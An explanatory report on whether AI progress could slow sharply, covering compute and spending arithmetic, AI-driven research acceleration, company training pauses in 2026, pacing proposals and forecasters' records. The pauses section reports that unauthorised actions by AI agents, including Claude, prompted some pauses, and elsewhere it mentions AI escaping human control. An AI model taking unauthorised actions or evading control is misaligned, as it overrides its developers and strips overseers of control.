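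Cunningham and colleagues present two views of how much data matters. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most progress credited to algorithms comes from improvements in data. Filtering out bad web pages seems to help only once, but companies may be able to keep producing new practice tasks, perhaps with AI's help. Others think most new algorithms let a model learn more from the same data, in which case data would not become a bottleneck.

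Companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on data, so nobody can calculate how fast that spending is growing or reliably estimate when data might run short. A shortage would probably be uneven, because training exercises are much easier to write for programming and mathematics than for messy office work.

### Diminishing returns

Even if none of these ran short, each further gain in capability would cost more than the last. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the ECI, Epoch AI's capability score, rises by about 4.5 points when compute doubles and 15 points when it increases tenfold (6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute). If nothing else improved, a company that spent $1 billion to gain 15 points would have to spend $10 billion for the next 15 and $100 billion for the 15 after that.

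This limit has always applied, and AI has still improved steadily because compute has grown exponentially. The question is what would happen if compute stopped growing exponentially.

### What if spending stops growing?

Better chips and better methods would still improve AI if spending stayed level. Effective compute combines all three influences:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in chip price-performance × growth in algorithmic efficiency

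Price-performance is how much computing a dollar buys. Algorithmic efficiency triples if developers need only a third as much compute to reach the same result. As an illustration, if spending and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year and price-performance grows 1.4-fold, effective compute grows 12.6-fold a year. If spending stops growing, that rate falls to 4.2-fold.

That looks like a loss of two-thirds, but capability follows the logarithm of effective compute. The new pace is therefore

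ln(4.2) / ln(12.6) ≈ 57%

of the old one, just short of a sharp slowdown, which requires less than 50%. The same calculation works for the other limits:

| What changes | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share of former pace |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6-fold | 100% |
| Developers' compute grows only 2.6-fold, as fast as the world's | 7.8-fold | 81% |
| Spending grows 1.5-fold instead of 3-fold | 6.3-fold | 73% |
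| Spending stops growing | 4.2-fold | 57% |
| Compute stops growing, as after the loss of Taiwan's factories | 3-fold | 43% |
| Spending stops growing and algorithmic progress falls from 3-fold to 2-fold | 2.8-fold | 41% |

A chip shortage or a moderate squeeze on money would slow AI noticeably but not halve its pace. A sharp slowdown would take a supply shock or a spending freeze that also damaged research. The disruption would have to last, because a sharp slowdown is defined over two years, and data centres that companies had already paid for would keep opening during the first.

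A freeze in investment is plausible. In Vanguard's figures, hyperscaler investment stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. AI developers could still increase their own spending by taking a larger share of the new capacity.

### How solid is the 57%?

The calculation assumes that capability follows the logarithm of effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues find that this has been nearly true over many orders of magnitude. With their slope of 6.5, 12.6-fold annual growth in effective compute would raise the ECI by 16.5 points a year, close to the actual 14 to 15. But companies have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024, so the relationship could have changed recently without anyone noticing. If returns are now falling faster than the logarithm implies, the pace after a freeze would be below 57%.

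The rate at which algorithms improve is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3-fold, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. At 10-fold, AI would keep 71% of its pace after a freeze in spending. At 2.5-fold, one estimate for large models at the training stage before reinforcement learning, it would keep 53%. The slowdown would be greater if spending had been growing faster before the freeze. If spending had been growing 4-fold, as Anthropic's has, and algorithms were improving 3-fold, AI would keep 51% of its pace.

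The weakest assumption is that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on spending. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. In the example, a small drop in algorithmic progress, from 3-fold to about 2.5-fold a year, is enough to turn a freeze into a sharp slowdown.

Some new methods also pay off only in larger models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which A is algorithmic efficiency, T is training compute and capability is

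C = min(A, T) × T

In this model, better algorithms raise capability only while A is smaller than T. If T stops growing, A eventually overtakes it and capability stops at T².

The actual slowdown could be milder than that. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected models to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount, as university laboratories already do.

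Even so, algorithmic progress would probably slow down. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort (people and computing combined) has roughly tripled each year, and that algorithmic efficiency has tripled too. If that relationship held during a freeze, algorithmic progress would gradually fall towards the growth rate of research effort. With a fixed budget, effort could grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, so algorithmic progress would end up at 1.4-fold a year or less. Effective compute would then grow by less than 2-fold a year, about a quarter of the former pace. It is unknown how soon this would happen, but a five-year freeze would be much worse than a two-year one.

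A company short of money might also cut research first. Világgazdaság reports that in the first half of 2026, only 27% of Anthropic's compute spending went on serving paying customers. The rest went on training, research, free users and other things. Cutting training and research would improve the company's finances but set back its next models.

### AI speeding up AI research

AI could make up for some of the lost growth by doing more of the research itself. The laboratories' own figures have risen quickly:

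- Anthropic staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of people, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models.
- OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute that runs coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

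All of these figures come from companies with an interest in impressive results, and none directly measures how much AI speeds up research. More code isn't necessarily better code, and OpenAI's figure measures how much it uses agents, not what they achieve. People also judge their own productivity badly. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, but when METR timed experienced programmers in an early 2025 experiment, AI made them slower.

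Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The top ECI score has risen at a steady rate since September 2024, which is consistent with that finding. A fourfold gain in one kind of work can have a small overall effect if researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would sustain itself, so that progress kept accelerating even if companies added no more people or computing. Their condition is

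return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1

This calculation uses a return to research of 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year. Better algorithms should raise the ECI as much as more compute does, so the last term is 6.5. Each new ECI point must therefore increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

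To estimate the actual figure, they compare two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which are 16 ECI points apart. If AI made researchers four times as productive over that range, each point raised their productivity by about 9%, because 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. They consider even a fourfold gain too high. If the gain was only twofold, each point added about 4%. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

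Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% a point, each improvement leads to another a little over half as large, and so on until the effect dies out. The improvements eventually add up to about 2.3 times the original one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. It warns that AI could cross the threshold before anyone sees faster progress, and that fast progress can also happen below it.

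The conclusion depends on how fast algorithms are improving. If they improve 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold while research effort triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% per ECI point. An actual figure of 9% would then exceed the threshold, though 4% would not. Cunningham and colleagues think each point is becoming more valuable, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

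One METR experiment suggests the effect may run out quickly. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors to this task had needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. The agents found the easy improvements cheaply, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars.

The agents also need computing power, so a freeze in spending would hold them back. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents doubles roughly every month, which can't last long on a fixed budget. If the agents' share of OpenAI's research compute is already above 1%, it can't grow 100-fold again.

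## Could AI companies or governments slow development on purpose?

AI companies slowed development on purpose in 2026, but mostly for weeks at a time, which is too short to show up clearly in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The waiting period that Anthropic now wants Congress to impose would probably slow progress by less than a third. To halve the pace for two years, governments in more than one country would have to impose much longer waits on most of the leading developers.

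### What the companies held back

| When in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | About four months |
| Summer | Anthropic | Some training environments | Several weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | No end date announced |
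| October | OpenAI | Planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

Unauthorised actions by AI agents prompted some of these steps. Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, reported OpenAI's August pause, and Reuters reported the shelved release. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covers Anthropic's summer pause, when the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The Mythos dates come from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter post that cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

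Amodei announced the latest delay on 30 November. Anthropic had meant to start pretraining in November and now plans to start in January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model, when it learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints Amodei's explanation that the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay.

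Smaller research projects have continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and Anthropic will wait longer if its security isn't good enough by January. The staff changes could matter more than the six-week delay. Dozens of technical employees have already moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 others are following. If they stay there, the teams that make models more capable will still be short-staffed after January.

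Companies kept releasing new models in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. By November Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version than the one OpenAI had shelved. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, most recently Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November.

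Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic's delay is real. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the training start. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one model and meant to use its chips for later stages of training anyway. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) mentions other cynical explanations for the pauses up to August, including a shortage of computing power and a wish to cut spending before going public.

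Anthropic told investors about the delay before it told everyone else. Its prospectus of 26 October mentions putting off pretraining "for more than a month". A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that the company rescheduled something. The next model may be delayed by less than that, because Anthropic can make up some of the time with its smaller research projects.

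### What Amodei and OpenAI propose

Amodei (2026) first called for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted AI companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries to coordinate limits on AI progress, and the United States to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. He thought even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to make models safer.

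One reason he gave for acting now was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, as models helped to build their successors. The ECI showed no such acceleration up to September. He could still be right, because Anthropic sees its own models before anyone else can test them, but the public evidence for a sudden change is weak.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turns this into an outline for a law. He still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Three of his five principles would make companies assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The other two would limit speed directly:

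- **A waiting period.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models. An agency could extend the wait substantially.
- **Capability thresholds.** Authorities could stop a company from training or deploying a model above a certain level of capability unless its safeguards were good enough. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei prefers this to a limit on computing power, and that he wants an agency to set the levels.

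The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait too, but only for 14 days. Safety and security research is exempt.

A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

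OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability p₁ to the first piece of a test text, p₂ to the second and so on up to the Nth, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a 1 in 10 chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it a 1 in 5 chance has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. The result depends on the test text and on how a company's software divides it into pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Perplexity also has no obvious point that marks human intelligence, so somebody would still have to decide where to set the ceiling.

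In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested an even more direct limit: an agreement to cap how fast frontier capability may grow each year. A cap of 6 ECI points a year would by itself produce a sharp slowdown if everyone obeyed it.

### How much time would this take away?

Six weeks is about a third of a four-month doubling in the length of task that AI can complete. If the whole frontier waited that long, the longest tasks within its reach would be about a fifth shorter than they would otherwise have been. On the ECI, the loss would be

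14 × 6/52 ≈ 1.6 points

The uncertainty in a single model's score is often larger than that. Over two years the top score would rise by about 26 points instead of 28, a reduction of 6%. The real effect of Anthropic's delay could be even smaller, because another company might set the record while Anthropic waits. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A waiting period would cost time with every generation of models. Suppose a generation takes T days to develop, the work can't start without help from the previous model, and the law adds a wait of w days. The new pace, as a share of the old one, is then

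T / (T + w)

With a generation every six months, a wait of 60 days leaves 75% of the pace and one of 90 days leaves 67%. These are cuts of 25% and 33%. The table gives the remaining pace for other cases:

| Time to develop a generation | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait | 180-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 87% | 60% | 50% | 34% |
| 6 months | 93% | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| 12 months | 96% | 86% | 80% | 67% |

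These cuts are upper limits, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. If that let them work at three-quarters of their usual speed, a 90-day wait would delay them by only about 22 days, and the pace with six-month generations would fall by 11% instead of 33%.

The wait matters more if AI speeds up research. Suppose better models halved the time needed to develop a generation, from six months to three. With a 90-day wait, a new generation would still arrive every six months, so the rule would cancel the acceleration without slowing AI below its present pace. Amodei compares it to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which limit the rate of the reaction.

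Anthropic's own 14-day rule would delay AI development very little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes six more generations before AI escapes human control, and finds that the rule would add 84 days in total. To gain the extra year that Amodei hopes for, Anthropic would have to apply the rule to 26 generations, or to four if the wait were 90 days.

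Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop, whatever its rivals do. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post explains why the company might refuse. If it believes that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well in its own hands and only a 60% chance in a rival's, it will think that stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. Rivals may think the same way about themselves, which is one reason to expect only short pauses unless a law binds everyone.

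### The obstacles to a binding limit

AI companies can't simply agree among themselves to limit development, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект* reports that Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support for this reason. So far each company has decided for itself, and OpenAI complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

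President Trump has rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has said that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn replies that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

The administration accepts some kinds of oversight. Siegler mentions a White House plan from August to vet frontier models before their wide release, and Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence supports steps similar to embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, and neither measure limits how quickly models may improve.

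Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and argued that developers make AI safe by working in the open. He said this before the pacing proposals, but Nvidia has a lot to lose from them. The Korea Times' *A handshake with Jensen* (2026) reports that Nvidia, besides selling the chips, owns stakes in some of its customers and has guaranteed their data-centre deals. Huang resigned on 12 November over a spy scandal, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after a campaign by investors and technology executives, several of them close to Trump. He would be an influential opponent of a law that reduced demand for chips.

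Some critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, adds that Amodei talks a lot about controlling AI but never about controlling the officials who could switch it off. These criticisms address whether the law would be a good one, but they don't show that it would fail to slow AI. Rules that drove out smaller developers might slow it further.

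Enforcement is a more serious problem for a forecast. The law would exempt safety research from the waiting period, but the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, so an inspector would need to know a lot about a company's work. Embedded evaluators are supposed to provide this knowledge. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises the idea but says that companies haven't given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. He also expects that a company acting in bad faith could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. OpenAI's proposal is even vaguer. UA.News notes that it doesn't explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

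A company could also keep its best models to itself. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, said after Amodei's first essay that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Epoch AI can score only models it has access to or has results for, so the top ECI score could stall while progress continued inside the laboratories. But if every model came out six months late from now on, the score would fall six months behind and then rise at the old rate.

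Chinese developers are the hardest to include in an agreement to slow down. Amodei puts the American lead over them at 6 to 12 months at most in ordinary circumstances, and he wants to protect it by restricting exports of advanced chips. That makes an agreement harder to reach. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's September plan an attempt to "curb China's AI development". Amodei thinks the two countries could agree more easily on joint tests or a ban on clearly dangerous uses. He thinks a broad international pause is unlikely soon because neither country could be sure the other was keeping to it.

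### What would count as a sharp slowdown?

To cause a sharp slowdown, a single pause would have to last more than a year, about nine times as long as Anthropic's delay. On the present trend, the top ECI score rises by 28 points in two years, and a sharp slowdown requires a rise of less than 14. This assumes that the pause stops progress completely and that progress then resumes at its old rate.

A slowdown would also have to include most of the leading companies. If the leader stopped for two years and its closest rival was three months behind, the record would stay the same for three months. The rival would then raise it at the usual pace, so the gain over the two years would be only an eighth smaller.

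The same reasoning applies to countries. Suppose every American developer stopped for two years while Chinese developers, 6 to 12 months behind, kept up their pace. The Chinese developers would catch up within a year and raise the top score by 14 to 21 points before the two years ended. Even 14 points is slightly too high to count as a sharp slowdown.

But Chinese companies would probably not keep up that pace. They rely partly on foreign chips, and Amodei wants to stop them from training their models on American models' answers, a practice called distillation. Without better American models to learn from, they would have to make more of the next improvements themselves. A complete American stop might therefore be enough on its own, but nobody with the power to order one is proposing it.

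Waiting periods would have to last about as long as it takes to develop a generation of models, around six months at the pace assumed above, and researchers would have to be unable to make progress with older models in the meantime. A 60 to 90 day wait could still matter in combination with something else, such as a freeze in spending. The freeze alone would leave about 57% of the present pace. If the two effects simply multiply, the full effect of the wait would reduce that to between 38% and 43%, and the milder cut of 11% would reduce it to about 51%.

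Capability thresholds could slow AI much more than waits, because the delay from a threshold has no fixed end. If an agency set a threshold just above today's best models and no company could meet the safety standard for 18 months, the frontier would not advance during that time. A threshold far above today's models, or a standard that companies could meet with a few weeks of work, would hardly slow anyone. Neither Amodei nor OpenAI has published a threshold level, so it is impossible to calculate the effect.

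The politics may also change before the end of 2031. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. Trump can veto a bill, but his term ends in January 2029, and the forecast includes slowdowns that begin up to almost three years later. A serious accident could change opinion faster than an election. For now, the pauses are "ad hoc decisions" by individual companies, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune.

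### Would any of the proposals restrict robots?

Amodei's five principles and OpenAI's two apply to frontier AI models, and none of them would limit how many robots people may build, sell or use. A welding arm with a fixed program contains no such model, and even the robot model π0.7 is built on a model far weaker than those the proposals cover.

A strict threshold could delay later robots that depend on the most capable AI. It could also slow the research behind them if engineers had to work without the newest models.

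The clearest proposal to ban any robots concerns weapons. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026 against lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. Such a treaty would not affect factory robots or robot vacuum cleaners.

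## What do forecasters expect, and how well have they done?

Most forecasters expect AI to keep improving, but their dates for human-level AI run from the late 2020s to well past 2050. No large panel seems to have answered a direct question about a sharp slowdown. Forecasters have usually underestimated how well AI would score on tests. Companies' robots have usually taken longer to do useful work than the companies predicted. Humanoid shipments are an exception, growing faster in 2026 than analysts expected.

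### Forecasts of human-level AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do most kinds of human work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) expects AGI. AI Impacts put similar questions to 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in 2025. For robots, the public forecasting site Metaculus has a question, *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, that only 19 people have answered.

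| Who | When | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, 2050 |
| The same panel, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, 2047 |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
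| AI Impacts, other researchers in the same survey | 2023 | Machines could fully take over every occupation | 2116 |
| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | AI outperforms the best human programmers | March 2027, in its scenario |
| Metaculus | 2026 | A robot on sale to the public builds a PC on its own | August 2030 |

The two AI Impacts dates are 69 years apart, although the events are nearly the same, because machines that did every task better and more cheaply could also take over every occupation. The change of wording therefore moved the forecast by more than the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast and the expert panel's.

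The panel's definition of AGI is also very demanding. The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Falling short in one occupation could delay the date by years. *AI 2027*'s first milestone requires success in programming alone, so the same person could consistently expect that milestone in 2027 and the panel's AGI in 2050. Metaculus has another question, on the first general AI system, which requires the AI to control a robot that assembles a complicated model car, so slow progress in robotics would delay that date but not the panel's.

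The experts' median year of 2050 assumes that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. There is an 80% chance that it will and, if it does, a 50% chance that it will do so by 2050, which gives about 40% overall. On the same assumption, the experts give a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, or about 20% overall. The overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

A forecaster's own answers can conflict. In 2022 the institute held a tournament on threats to humanity, in which 169 people made forecasts over several months. Hadshar and the institute later put the participants' figures for AI spending and algorithmic progress into a model built by Epoch AI. With the superforecasters' figures, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the institute asked the superforecasters directly about an AI-driven jump of more than 15% in world output by then, they gave it a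 3.75% chance.

### What the forecasts imply about a slowdown

The closest question in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) concerned "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress by 2030. Even the slow scenario involves large advances, so anyone who expected AI to stall had no suitable option. Panelists also had to guess what share of the panel would pick each scenario, which is not the same as estimating its probability. The institute corrected its summary after readers noticed the difference.

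Two other answers contain a hidden forecast of a slowdown. The panel predicted METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which is shorter than the usual 50% horizon. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began in April 2026. Panelists said how long it would be at the end of the year, and when it would reach eight hours. The doubling times below follow from their median answers:

| Group | End of 2026 | Eight hours reached | Doubling time during 2026 | Doubling time afterwards |
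|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 29–39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 10–20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 85–93 months |

Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that growth, measured by doubling time, will be at least four times slower from 2027. But the experts answered the questions separately and may never have compared their answers. People often choose a distant year for anything that sounds difficult, so the answers in the table could reflect carelessness as much as a belief that progress will stall.

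The 2030 date already looks too late. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Even if that horizon doubled only every seven months, it would pass eight hours around February 2027.

Ren, who expects little slowdown, published a set of dated forecasts. In one, Ren gave a 90% chance that by the end of March 2027 AI agents would succeed at least half the time on software tasks that take people eight hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark 13 months before the deadline.

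### Why some people expect slower change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them are separate processes with different speeds. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work. High benchmark scores don't shorten a hospital's safety checks. Brooks likewise argues that each technology that reshaped the world's economy took more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to do so.

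This is a good argument against expecting sudden mass unemployment or a robot in every home, but a much weaker one for expecting capability to slow. The Epoch index can rise whether or not hospitals buy the technology, and AI companies can use a new model in their own research before the rest of society adopts it.

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence because they learn mostly from text, whereas a small child learns how objects behave by watching and touching them. His case is strongest for robots, which have to predict what will happen when they push something. One reply is that π0.7, the robot model that folds laundry, was developed from a model for text and images. LeCun may also be right about the limits of language models but wrong about the next few years, because an approach that never reaches human-level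 intelligence can still improve a lot.

The philosopher Toby Ord has a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. AI companies could expand reinforcement learning cheaply while it used a tiny part of their computing power. Once it uses a large part, expanding it tenfold costs about as much as expanding all their computing power tenfold. Ord also finds that reinforcement learning yields less per unit of computing than earlier kinds of training did. His argument fits the calculations for money and chips, but researchers may find better methods before the cheap gains run out.

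Brooks is sceptical about humanoids in particular. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he predicts that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He also thinks walking humanoids will stay too dangerous for people to stand near unless somebody invents new mechanisms. Lighter robots do less damage when they fall, but they can't carry much or hold up an elderly person. He does expect useful robots, many with wheels and simple grippers, and he expects companies to keep calling them humanoids.

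### Why others expect faster change

The AI Futures Project has short timelines because it expects AI to help build better AI. In *AI 2027*, programs first surpass the best human coders, then speed up the research that produces their successors, and by the end of 2027 they are far better than people at all of this work. Amodei's claim of a sudden acceleration in 2026 rests on the same idea.

This argument is attractive because it only requires a few companies to automate a few thousand jobs, in a kind of work that AI already does well. Society wouldn't have to change. The main objection is that faster coding doesn't supply the computing power that experiments need. Company leaders also know things that outsiders don't, but they have products to sell and investors to satisfy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that its experts expected much less progress than company leaders did.

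*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares five groups of forecasters and finds that all of them moved their forecasts for AGI earlier in recent years. It doesn't rate any of the groups as especially reliable. If forecasts were unbiased, earlier and later revisions should roughly balance over time. A long run in one direction suggests that forecasters were adjusting too little, although one big surprise, such as ChatGPT, could have moved them all at once.

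### How forecasts about AI have turned out

The 2022 tournament is the best test of forecasters' accuracy because the participants gave probabilities long before the results were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A post by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) adds the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

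| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same advances in language models contributed to all four results, so the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than to four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. The experts did better here, but *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate over all 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025.

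The tournament's spending forecasts were also too low. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million. Stanford's *AI Index* later estimated that Google had spent about $191 million on computing to train Gemini Ultra in 2023. Participants expected the cost to grow by between 6% and 20% a year after 2024. At 20%, the experts' $60 million would reach about $86 million by 2026, whereas Brooks puts the cost of training a new language model in the billions.

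People who predicted a slowdown in 2022 argued that training costs seemed stuck at around $10 million, funding was getting harder to raise, developers were short of data, and the older trend would soon have exceeded any company's budget. People make nearly the same argument today. Its failure in 2022 is a reason to be cautious about it now, but a tenfold increase in spending would now require tens of billions of dollars more, compared with another hundred million or so in 2022.

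Forecasts of algorithmic progress are harder to check because the tournament's question was about image recognition, while later estimates are mostly about language models. One team had already noticed that nobody was submitting new results to the public table of image-recognition efficiency. The superforecasters expected efficiency to improve 1.2- to 1.6-fold a year, and the experts expected 1.4- to 1.7-fold. The later estimates are 3-fold or more.

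The panel has continued to guess low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and…*, in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, but that was only 5 of 15 problems, so its true success rate could plausibly have been as low as 12%. Older models had already solved three of the problems between them.

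Forecasters were also slow to see AI catching up with them. In autumn 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10–15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. De Neufville, who had written only a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched skilled forecasters. This means the test showed no clear difference between the two, which doesn't prove that AI has beaten the very best forecasters.

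These AI forecasters might do poorly on questions about a slowdown, such as "How fast will AI improve if investment halves?" Such questions are conditional, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the forecasters did much worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

Some forecasts overestimated how fast AI would progress. Elon Musk said in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, and it wasn't. The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario was still more accurate than panels that gave the actual results a 10% or 20% chance.

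### How forecasts about robots have turned out

The IFR's forecasts for industrial robots have missed in both directions:

| Year of forecast | Year forecast | Installations expected | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2011 | 140,000 | 166,000 | 16% too low |
| 2018 | 2021 | 630,000 | 526,000 | 20% too high |
| 2022 | 2025 | 690,000 | about 602,000 | 15% too high |
| 2023 | 2023 | over 590,000 | 541,000 | 9% too high |
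| 2025 | 2025 | 575,000 | about 602,000 | 4% too low |

Both three-year forecasts were too high, which is a reason to be careful with the IFR's figure for 2029. The 2018 forecast was made before the pandemic, which may partly explain its error. Five forecasts are too few to establish a bias, but errors of 20% are much smaller than the change needed for robots to disappear.

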